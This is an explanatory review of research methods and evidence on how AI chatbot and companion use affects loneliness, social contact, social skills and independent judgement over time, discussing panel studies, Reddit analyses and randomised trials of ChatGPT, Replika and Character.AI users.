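# Measuring the Long-Run Effects of AI Use on Human Relationships, Social Skills and Independent Judgement

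## What a long-run effect is and why it is hard to show

A long-run effect of AI use is a lasting difference between how a person fares and how they would have fared without using AI. The disputed effects are on friendships, social skills, the ability to form one's own beliefs, and competence at tasks without AI. Psychologists and economists have studied similar questions about television and social media for decades, and many of their methods also apply to AI. Evidence about these effects is also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesised slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

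Two imaginary users illustrate the range of AI use. A widower talks every evening to Replika, a companion chatbot (an AI system that people use mainly for company). An accountant asks ChatGPT, a general assistant (one that people use mainly for tasks and information), questions she used to ask the colleague at the next desk. Both may end up talking to fewer people, and the accountant may also become better or worse at her job. If after five years he were lonelier than his neighbours and she were more capable than hers, those differences would not show that AI had any effect, because he may have been lonelier from the start and she may always have been good at her job.

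### How many people use AI, and for what

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The most detailed account of what they use it for is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sorted a large sample of conversations by topic without any person reading them. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and more than 70% of all use was unrelated to work. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, a figure cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The accountant is therefore a typical ChatGPT user, unlike the widower.

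The share of messages about social matters is a poor guide to the share of people who use AI for them, though, because many people do so occasionally. In Zhao and colleagues' study of 625 ChatGPT users, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 3.2% of the conversations collected, but only a fifth of the participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

Surveys of people therefore give much larger numbers, which depend heavily on the definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months, but the most common of these purposes was amusing oneself. A fifth of the 27% had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, or about one in twenty adult internet users. Of this group, 83% had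 used ChatGPT in those six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion service, so a study confined to companion chatbots would probably miss much of the use of AI for companionship.

Younger people report more of it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) summarises a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, which means that many of the companion users must have had one too.

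### Six outcomes and how researchers measure them

Public argument tends to run several outcomes together. They need separate measures, because AI use could improve one and damage another.

- **Loneliness** is a feeling: the sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants.
- **Contact** is behaviour: how many people someone talks to, how often and for how long.
- **Ties** are structure: who is connected to whom, which researchers chart by asking people to name their friends and confidants.
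- **Social skill** is an ability, such as starting a conversation or getting through a disagreement, and it takes a test of performance to measure it well.
- **Epistemic independence** is the ability and habit of forming, checking and revising one's own beliefs without deferring to one source.
- **Competence** is how well a person can do a task, which shows most clearly in unassisted performance, when the AI is not available.

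Replika might make the widower feel less lonely, and he might stop going to his card club because of that. He would then see other people less, and after a year or two he might lose touch with the other players. A researcher who measured only loneliness would record a success and miss the drop in contact.

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, as Zhao and colleagues did. The current version, by the psychologist Daniel Russell, has twenty questions, such as how often a person feels left out or has someone to turn to. None contains the word "lonely", because people are reluctant to apply it to themselves. Each answer runs from 1 (never) to 4 (always). The researcher reverses the scores for positively worded questions, then averages all the scores to get a number between 1 and 4. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert results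 into standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores on a measure.

The loneliness scale works well over weeks but is weaker over decades, because loneliness depends on expectations. Someone who gradually comes to expect less of other people could score as less lonely without having any more company. Also, a Replika user who is asked whether they have someone to turn to may think of Replika.

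The simplest way to measure social contact is to ask people how many others they met in the past week and how long they spent with them, but people remember this only roughly. Daily phone surveys, a method known as experience sampling, give them less time to forget. Zhao and colleagues sent eleven such surveys, each asking how many people the participant had interacted with that day and how long they had spent socialising and working. Averaging many short reports removes some of the noise, though people get tired of answering and skip days, perhaps the busy ones.

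Asking people what effect AI has had on them does not work, because feeling helped in the moment is different from being less lonely in general. The Gallup survey gives an example from another technology. Young people who coped with loneliness by scrolling through online content rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, while higher loneliness was more common among those who frequently communicated online with strangers or online-only friends. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the Elon survey, 20% of the social users said they had used AI for companionship when lonely, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone.

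### Displacement, compensation and practice

Three hypotheses compete to explain how AI use might change a person's social life.

*Displacement* means that AI use replaces contact with people or practice at a skill. Zhao and colleagues describe two routes. The accountant may ask ChatGPT a question she would otherwise have asked a colleague, or ChatGPT may take over a task that used to bring her into contact with colleagues. Both can happen even if she isn't looking for company. If displacement is the right explanation, contact should fall after people take up AI, recover when they give it up, and fall most among people who had plenty of contact before.

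Zhao and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an assistant that saves time at work could leave more time for friends, in which case contact should rise with use. They tested this indirectly by having some participants give up AI assistants for two weeks and others for a single day. The two-week group socialised with more people and reported no significant change in working hours, which counts somewhat against the time-saving explanation, at least over two weeks.

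*Compensation* means that people who already lack company use AI to make up for it. The widower downloads Replika because his wife has died, and he had few evening visitors for it to replace. If this explanation is right, people should use AI more after a bereavement or a move to a new city. Using it should ease their loneliness without much reducing their contact with others, and taking the chatbot away should make them lonelier.

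*Practice* means that talking to AI works as rehearsal for talking to people. Some people use it with that in mind. In the Elon survey, 17% of the social users had role-played situations they might face, and 53% said they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. If the hypothesis is right, social skill should improve first, contact with people should then increase, and the gains should last after the person stops using the chatbot. A similar question arises for competence, since an assistant could teach the accountant tax law or spare her from learning it.

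These hypotheses are hard to separate with a single survey. Displacement and compensation both imply that heavy companion users will be lonelier than other people, the first because AI makes them lonelier and the second because lonely people seek it out. The hypotheses can also all be true, of different people or of the same person at different times. For example, Replika might make up for the widower's lack of company in his first winter alone, but by his third it might be taking the place of new acquaintances.

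### The effect as a difference between two lives

To say what an effect is, statisticians imagine two versions of each person. Let $Y(1)$ be a person's score on some outcome with AI use and $Y(0)$ the score the same person would have had at the same moment without it. The average effect among users is

$$\text{effect} = \text{average of } \big[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,\big].$$

For any user, only $Y(1)$ happens. $Y(0)$ is the counterfactual, which every research design must estimate from other people or other data.

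The tempting substitute is the score of people who do not use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companion-chatbot users average 2.5 on the four-point loneliness scale and non-users average 2.2. The gap is 0.3. But suppose also that the users were lonelier people to begin with, and would have averaged 2.4 had they never opened the app. Then

$$\underbrace{2.5 - 2.2}_{\text{gap: } 0.3} \;=\; \underbrace{(2.5 - 2.4)}_{\text{effect: } 0.1} \;+\; \underbrace{(2.4 - 2.2)}_{\text{selection: } 0.2}.$$

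Two thirds of the gap is due to selection, meaning that users differed from non-users before they used AI. The survey could also show the same gap if the chatbot reduced loneliness. If users would have averaged 2.7 without the chatbot, then it lowered their loneliness by 0.2, but they would still score 0.3 above non-users.

Most of the alarming figures don't show whether AI use came before the harm or after it. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers said they could not determine which came first. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Those who used AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health, but Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the foundation, also warned that the survey could not show which caused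 the other. The developmental psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the influence may run both ways, with struggling children seeking out AI and the AI then making things worse.

If Maheux is right, researchers need to be careful with the usual way of adjusting for differences between users and non-users, which is to compare people who are equally lonely, of the same age and so on. This helps if they measured loneliness before the AI use began. But if they measured it a year later, the chatbot may already have caused some of that loneliness, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the chatbot's effect along with the differences that existed beforehand. Researchers also can't adjust for traits they didn't measure.

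Selection probably biases comparisons of competence in the opposite direction. Chatterji and colleagues found that using ChatGPT for work is more common among educated people in highly paid professions. Simply comparing their skills with those of non-users would make ChatGPT's effect on skills look better than it is.

A study also has to specify what "without AI" means. Without ChatGPT, the accountant might ask her colleague, search the web or guess. If she would have asked her colleague, using ChatGPT means one fewer conversation, but if she would have searched the web, it may not change her social contact at all. And if everyone else in the office has ChatGPT, taking hers away does not bring back the office where people asked each other questions. Her colleagues' use could still affect her. An effect on people who do not use the technology themselves is called a spillover, and a comparison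 of individuals within the office can miss it entirely.

### Effects that fade, build up or wait for a generation

Even a perfect estimate of $Y(0)$ for one month would not establish the long-run effect. Suppose a trial finds a rise in loneliness of 0.05 points after four weeks. That result is equally consistent with an effect that fades and one that grows. If half of the remaining effect wears off every month, less than 0.01 points is left three months later. If each month of use adds another 0.05, the effect is 0.6 after a year, which is very large. After five years it would cover the entire range of the scale, so growth like that must level off at some point.

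An early effect of AI use could fade as the novelty wears off, since people who chatted with a new app for an hour a day may gradually use it less. It could also grow, because friendships need upkeep, and a friend whom someone calls less often this year may stop calling back next year.

Zhao and colleagues found some hints of effects that build over time. The difference in daily social interactions between their two groups widened over the fortnight, and the drop in loneliness, about 0.10 SD during the trial, was still there two weeks after people were free to use AI again. The drop was also larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, though how much they used it each day made no difference. The link with account age is what we would expect if the social harm of AI accumulates over years, but it is weak evidence. The experiment did not assign starting dates, so early adopters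 may differ from latecomers in other ways. Participants who had given up AI also reported stronger feelings of competence and autonomy at the follow-up, though they had shown no significant difference when the two weeks without AI ended. However, only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up, and feeling competent is not the same as performing well without AI.

The hardest effect to show is one that appears only in people who grow up with AI. The widower learned to make friends, and the accountant learned her trade, before either had a chatbot, so displacement would reduce their practice of skills they already had. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the youngest people in Gallup's survey were about 11. Children now start earlier. In a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion, and nearly three-quarters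 had done so by 13. Researchers cannot measure how this affects their social skills at 30 until they are about 30, and by then there may be hardly anyone their age who grew up without AI to compare them with. Comparing them with older generations would mix the effect of AI with that of everything else that changed in between.

### The models change during the study

A five-year study of ChatGPT or Replika would test a series of different products under one name, whereas a five-year drug trial tests the same pill throughout. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, calls companion AI "a moving target" because providers keep updating the models, the hidden instructions that shape their behaviour, the memory features and the rules on what they may discuss. A companion's personality can change while someone is in a relationship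 with it. People's habits change too. For instance, after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media rose to 7.8%.

AI products may be updated during a long study, which causes two problems. First, the effect of prolonged use is hard to separate from the effect of an update. If loneliness among users starts rising in the eighth month, the cause could be eight months of use or an update in the seventh, and researchers cannot tell which if everyone joined at the same time. Recruiting people in waves helps, because some will then meet the update in their second month and others in their eighth. Second, the results apply only to the particular sequence of versions people used, although a control group followed over the same period still allows a fair estimate of the total effect of that sequence.

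The other problem is that a long study may be less relevant by the time it comes out. The models in it may have been off the market for years, and a newer one might be better at encouraging people to go back to their friends, or better at keeping them talking to it. Researchers can avoid the updates by running a fixed model of their own for the whole period, but fewer and fewer people would choose to use that model. Li and colleagues recommend public logs of changes that affect safety, and repeated audits over time. With dated records, researchers could at least check whether a change in the participants coincided with a change in the product.

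## Following the same people for months or years

In a panel study, researchers ask the same people about their loneliness and AI use at fixed intervals, without assigning them to groups. Each round of questions is called a wave. Unlike a single survey, a panel study can at least show whether loneliness or AI use came first. Researchers can check whether people who used AI more at one wave had become lonelier by the next, and whether lonelier people had increased their AI use.

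The interval between waves and the total length of a panel study limit what it can find. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier within a month and the feeling then wears off, a study with a year between waves will probably miss it. A study that stops after one year will miss harm that takes three years to build up.

### The cross-lagged model and its flaw

The standard way to analyse a panel is the cross-lagged model, a pair of equations. Let $L_{i,t}$ be the loneliness of person $i$ at wave $t$, and $U_{i,t}$ that person's AI use. Then

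$$L_{i,t} = a_t + \alpha L_{i,t-1} + \beta\, U_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

$$U_{i,t} = c_t + \gamma\, U_{i,t-1} + \delta L_{i,t-1} + v_{i,t}$$

The terms $a_t$ and $c_t$ are averages for each wave, and $e$ and $v$ stand for everything the equations leave out. The coefficients of interest are $\beta$, which links earlier AI use to later loneliness among people who were equally lonely before, and $\delta$, which links earlier loneliness to later AI use. The coefficient $\beta$ should be positive if AI use makes people lonelier, and $\delta$ should be positive if lonely people seek out AI, though both can be positive at once.

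The flaw is that $\beta$ can be positive even if AI has no effect on anyone. Suppose the widower usually scores 2.6 for loneliness on the four-point scale, and his neighbour, who never uses AI, usually scores 2.0. In March the widower has a good month and the neighbour a bad one, so both score 2.3. By July they are back to 2.6 and 2.0. The equations treat them as two people who were equally lonely in March, one of whom used Replika and became lonelier by 0.3, while the other didn't use it and became less lonely by 0.3. Enough pairs like this will produce a positive $\beta$, even though each person only returned to their usual level.

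Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman set out this problem in *A Critique of the Cross-Lagged Panel Model* (2015) and proposed a remedy, the random-intercept version. It first splits each score into three parts:

$$L_{i,t} = \mu_t + B_i + l_{i,t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average of the whole sample at that wave, $B_i$ (the random intercept) is how far the person usually sits above or below the average, and $l_{i,t}$ is how far they are from their own usual level at the moment. AI use splits in the same way, with $u_{i,t}$ as the momentary part. The lagged equations then apply only to the momentary parts:

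$$l_{i,t} = \alpha^{*} l_{i,t-1} + \beta^{*} u_{i,t-1} + e^{*}_{i,t}$$

In March the widower used Replika exactly as much as usual, so his $u$ was zero and his return to 2.6 adds nothing to $\beta^{*}$. That coefficient is positive only if people tend to become lonelier than usual after they use AI more than usual. The method needs at least three waves, because two aren't enough to distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary state.

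The model has two limits that matter for AI. First, a change in someone's life can still bias its estimates. Retirement, for example, may make the widower both use Replika more and feel lonelier. Second, and worse for long-run questions, the model treats each person's usual loneliness as fixed. If five years of Replika had already raised the widower's from 2.2 to 2.6 before the study began, the increase would be part of $B_i$, and the model would not count it as an effect of Replika. A null result from a one-year panel is therefore weak evidence against harm that builds up slowly.

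### A year of chatbot use in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, ran the most informative general-population panel on AI and loneliness to date, following more than 2,000 adults for 12 months in four waves four months apart. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. At each wave, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% had done so at each wave, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

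Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated participants had felt over those four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, the influence seemed to run both ways. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their chatbot use felt more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

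Folk told 404 Media for *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* that both links on the single question were small and about equal in size. He warned against calling the result a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The study recorded some of these changes, such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, but couldn't record all of them.

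In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that only one measure changed because social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a modest amount of chatbot use would hardly reshape within months. That is plausible, though Hedrih reports that participants who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later. The broad measure could therefore register a serious social loss during the study, but any effect of chatbot use on it was too small or too slow to show up.

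Folk and Dunn found no significant rise in chatbot use after a breakup or any other major life event they tracked, although the compensation hypothesis predicts more use after a loss. Feeling isolated predicted social chatbot use, but events that often isolate people did not, perhaps because too few participants went through each one.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) is a shorter panel study of 1,200 Chinese students who completed three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third, after adjustment for earlier loneliness. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about social interaction at the next wave, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Hu used the ordinary cross-lagged model, so lasting differences between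 students could explain some of these associations. The results differ from Folk and Dunn's but don't directly contradict them, because feeling supported by a chatbot is not the same as using one a lot.

### A year on Character.AI

Folk and Dunn's participants were ordinary adults, most of whom did not use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. The questions covered how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how willing they were to tell them personal things. The researchers measured well-being as the average of six items, only one of which was loneliness.

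People who used the chatbots more intensively at baseline tended to keep doing so, and a year later they relied on them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. But none of the three aspects of use at baseline had a significant direct link to well-being a year later in a model that controlled for well-being at baseline and use at follow-up.

The main result is an indirect association between use at baseline and well-being at follow-up. Heavier users at baseline were also heavier users at follow-up, and heavier users at follow-up had lower well-being than their starting scores would predict. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect association of −0.03 SD for intensity and −0.02 SD each for companionship and disclosure. These associations are very small, since a fall of 0.03 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

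Another possible path is through time spent with people in person. At follow-up, users whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. The product is again about −0.02. This pattern is consistent with chatbot use displacing time with people, but the order of events is assumed. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only once, in the same survey as later chatbot use and later well-being. The same numbers could arise if people first became unhappy, then withdrew from their friends and then turned to Character.AI. They could also arise if some users had always spent little time with others, since the model includes no earlier measure of contact.

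In one robustness check, the team replaced chatbot use at follow-up with simulated blends of baseline and follow-up use, to imitate use at some point during the year. The association with well-being stayed negative in every version, but it weakened as the blend moved closer to baseline. This pattern would appear if chatbots quickly lowered well-being and the effect soon faded, or if unhappiness led people to use chatbots.

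The association between intensive chatbot use and well-being had the opposite sign in an earlier survey by the same group, which questioned users only once. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,131 Character.AI users. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026, and Stanford University's AI institute announced it under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), but the 12% who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had lower well-being than the others (−0.48). Heavy users may have been fairly contented when surveyed, and some may have become less so later. The survey can't establish whether companionship use lowers well-being either. The team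 says that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them intensively.

### Who drops out

The Character.AI panel lost 63% of its participants. This would bias the result if the people who left were changing differently from those who stayed.

The team had recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 60% of the original sample were no longer active there when the follow-up began, which accounts for roughly 700 of the 743 people lost. People who scored higher on intensity or well-being at baseline were also less likely to return. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning, and each additional standard deviation of well-being with about 27% lower odds. Single people made up 41% of the first wave and 52% of the second.

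Average life satisfaction among the Character.AI users was 4.99 out of 7 at the first wave and 4.41 a year later, but the first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back. Happier people were less likely to come back, so the difference between the averages may overstate any decline. Without a comparison group of non-users, we also can't tell how much of any real decline would have happened anyway.

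To reduce the bias, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. They used each person's baseline answers to estimate their chance of returning, then added a term based on this estimate to the main equations. The method works best with a factor that affects whether people return but does not otherwise affect their well-being. The strongest predictor of return was how many Prolific tasks a person had completed before. This factor is not ideal, because someone who does thousands of paid surveys may well spend more time at home alone.

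No correction can recover what happened to people after they left the study. A user who found a partner, deleted the app and stopped answering surveys would be missing from the second wave, and so would one who became too depressed to answer. Losing the first user would make Character.AI look worse than it is, and losing the second would make it look better. Folk and Dunn have a milder form of this problem, since 979 of their 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

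### Replika users on Reddit

Researchers can use existing records instead of relying on participants to return. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the public Reddit posts of people who wrote about "my Replika", from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users to others with similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress in the earlier year. The three comparison groups were people who posted about ChatGPT and similar assistants, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither.

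Their main estimate, a difference-in-differences, is the change among Replika users minus the change among matched users over the same length of time:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Replika}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Software trained on Reddit posts classified each post by whether it expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share expressing suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. The paper also gives the loneliness gap in relative terms, as 63% to 106%, which sounds far larger because such posts are rare.

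Replika may not have caused the whole increase. The team dated each person's start from their first post in a Replika forum, so posts in those forums could appear only in the second year. People discuss companionship and loneliness there, so those posts could raise the measured share even if nobody felt any worse. The software also mislabels about one post in ten, and its errors cancel out only if they are equally common in both years.

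Timing is another difficulty, because many of the 18 companion users the team interviewed had turned to chatbots during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup. Matching on a whole year of posts won't detect a breakup in the last two weeks of that year, and someone who had just been through one would probably write sadder posts in the following year with or without Replika.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, draws a stronger conclusion about contact with others in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's account of the study: "Over time, people stop reaching out." The Reddit data support this only weakly. Replika users' replies to other people, relative to their own new posts, fell slightly compared with two of the groups and did not change significantly compared with the third. Replying to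 strangers on Reddit is also a poor measure of how often people see their friends.

### When the internet was new

The evidence on AI in 2026 resembles the evidence on the internet in 1998. Robert Kraut, an author of both Character.AI studies, led a Carnegie Mellon University team that gave Pittsburgh families computers and internet access in 1995 and 1996. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people through their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink and became lonelier and more depressed. The title refers to these effects occurring even though people used the internet mostly to communicate.

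The study had weaknesses that also apply to AI panels. Gross, Juvonen and Gable (2002) pointed out that it had no comparison group without the internet, so it could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. The families had also started with more friends and stronger ties than most people, so they had more to lose.

In the follow-up, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2002) analysed data from 208 members of the original families over about three years and found that the harm had largely gone. A chapter based on the same work, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues' *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, reports that heavier internet use was associated with rising depression in the first period and falling depression in the second. Its link with loneliness disappeared in the second period, and only the increase in stress persisted.

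The researchers could not say why. The families may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet itself may have improved, since few of their friends and relatives were online in 1995 and many more were by 1998. A panel that follows one group of early adopters can't separate these explanations, and the same will be true of a panel of early chatbot users.

To test the effect in a later period, the team recruited a second panel of 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They tried to make it an experiment by giving free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers. This failed because 84% of the other half got access on their own within six months, so the team analysed the data as an ordinary panel. The results were mostly encouraging. People who used the internet more saw more of their friends and family face to face, and their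 social circles grew. In this panel, 83% completed the last survey, compared with 37% in the Character.AI study.

The averages combined two opposite trends, however. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier, a pattern the team called "rich get richer". Evidence conflicts on whether chatbot use follows the same pattern. In Hu's panel, feeling supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness among students who already had plenty of support from people, but not among those who had little. In the one-off Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, the link between intensive use and higher well-being was, if anything, stronger among people with small social networks.

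The harms of chatbots will not necessarily fade too. If the internet became better for people's social lives because their friends joined it, companion chatbots mostly can't improve in the same way. When a friend starts using Replika, the widower's own Replika does not become a better way of reaching her, and if she now spends her evenings talking to a chatbot, she may be harder to reach than before. But the precedent does show that the first year or two of a technology can be a bad guide to the next few, even when the early study followed the right people and measured the right things.

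### How the analyst's choices change the answer

Two competent teams can analyse the same survey and reach different conclusions. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski showed how much the results can vary, using three large American and British surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers. An analyst has to decide which questions measure well-being and which measure technology use, whether to rely on the teenager's answers or the parent's, and which family circumstances to adjust for. For the British survey alone, Orben and Przybylski counted more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices.

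They ran a large number of these analyses and compared the results, a method known as specification curve analysis. Some combinations gave a clearly negative association between technology use and well-being, while others gave none or a positive one. Overall, the association was negative but tiny, with technology use explaining at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06). Wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being than technology use did. This work compared teenagers at one point in time, so it is weak evidence about cause, but panel studies involve the same choices, plus others such as the interval between surveys and whether to include a random intercept.

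The AI studies are exposed to the same problem. Folk and Dunn's results pointed to a vicious circle when they used the question about isolation, but the broader measure suggested only that lonely people turn to chatbots, without much consequence. They published both results and described their analysis as exploratory. In the one-off Character.AI survey, the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intensive users when the team defined companionship by people's stated main purpose. That difference disappeared when the team defined it by how people described their relationship with the chatbots. In the Character.AI panel, the three indirect paths through continued use had p-values between 0.025 and 0.048, just under the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so slightly different choices might have made some of them statistically non-significant.

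Researchers can guard against this by publishing their analysis plan before they see the data, or by running every reasonable version of the analysis, as Orben and Przybylski did. Neither precaution accounts for a cause the survey didn't measure, such as a breakup.

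## Trials that assign people to talk to a chatbot

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who talks to the chatbot. Suppose a researcher tossed a coin for each of a thousand widowers and gave Replika to those who got heads. Before the first conversation, the two groups would have about the same average loneliness, number of friends and number of troubles that nobody thought to ask about. Their average $Y(0)$, the score without AI use, would therefore be about the same. The selection part of any later gap between the groups would be close to zero, and the rest would be the effect of being given Replika.

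Assigning people to talk to a chatbot limits how long a trial can run and how realistic it is. Researchers usually have to pay people to chat every day, so the trials described here ranged from a single conversation to six weeks. Unlike the widower, most participants had not gone looking for a companion.

### What the comparison group does instead

The simplest trials compare people who are given a chatbot with people who are not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented AI companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which college students who used Replika became less lonely than a control group and more confident in social situations. But participants know whether they have a chatbot, and PsyPost points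 out that students who guess they are in the experimental group may report improvement for that reason alone.

Giving the comparison group something else to do reduces this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (18 questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships) or in how they rated the task's effect on their relationships.

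The groups did differ on one outcome, the wish for company and support. On days 7 and 14, it was stronger among the Replika users, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale against about 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 there was no significant difference. Perhaps chatting with Replika makes people want more company, which could lead them to see their friends or to return to Replika. But Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on five outcomes at three points after the first day, and a chance finding among 15 comparisons would not be surprising.

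The trial compared Replika with word games, and both groups spent ten minutes a day alone with a screen. If chatbots do harm by taking up time that people would have spent with others, the games would do the same harm, so it wouldn't show up as a difference between the groups. The trial can therefore only test for effects specific to talking to Replika.

The third option is to compare the chatbot with a person. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, by around 9% according to 404 Media. Chatting with the AI worked no better than the journal. The amount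 of conversation probably doesn't explain why texting a student worked better than chatting with the AI, since Gizmodo reports that both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day.

The two groups also differed in other ways. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student might also introduce someone to other people. The earlier meeting and any difference in memory make it harder to tell whether a chatbot's words can comfort as well as a person's. The possible introductions are not really a flaw, because they are part of what someone gives up by talking to a chatbot instead.

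The results of these trials can differ without contradicting each other, because talking to a chatbot could be better than doing nothing, about as good as doing a crossword and worse than talking to a fellow student.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Some people assigned to use a chatbot lose interest in it, and some people in the comparison group start using one on their own. Comparing the actual users with everyone else reintroduces selection bias, because people who choose to use a chatbot may already differ from those who don't.

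Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Of 200 people, 100 get the chatbot and 100 don't, and both groups finish with an average loneliness of 2.20 on the four-point scale. In the chatbot group, 30 people happen to make new friends during the month, stop opening the app and finish with an average of 1.90. The other 70 must then average 2.33. A researcher who compared only these 70 with the comparison group would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had raised loneliness by 0.13 points.

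The remedy is to compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of being given the chatbot, which is smaller than the effect of using it if many people ignore it. Researchers can correct for that without breaking up the groups:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in outcome between the assigned groups}}{\text{difference in the share of users between the assigned groups}}$$

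If 80% of the chatbot group and 10% of the comparison group use a chatbot, and the groups differ by 0.07 SD, the effect of use is 0.07 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10 SD. This figure applies to people who used the chatbot only because they were assigned to. It assumes that the assignment affects people only through their use of the chatbot.

Full intention-to-treat analysis needs final scores from everyone, including people who drop out. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 155 people who finished, as they had announced in advance. About 12 people left the Replika group and 16 left the word-game group. The similar numbers are reassuring, but the people who left one group could still have differed from those who left the other.

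The distinction between assigned and chosen use matters most for the best-known trial in this field. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment run by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to communicate by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, for a total of nine conditions. Participants used the chatbot for an average of a little over five minutes a day.

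All nine conditions included a chatbot, so the trial can compare voice with text but can't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than not having one. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end of the month, but without a group that had no chatbot, we can't know whether that would have happened anyway.

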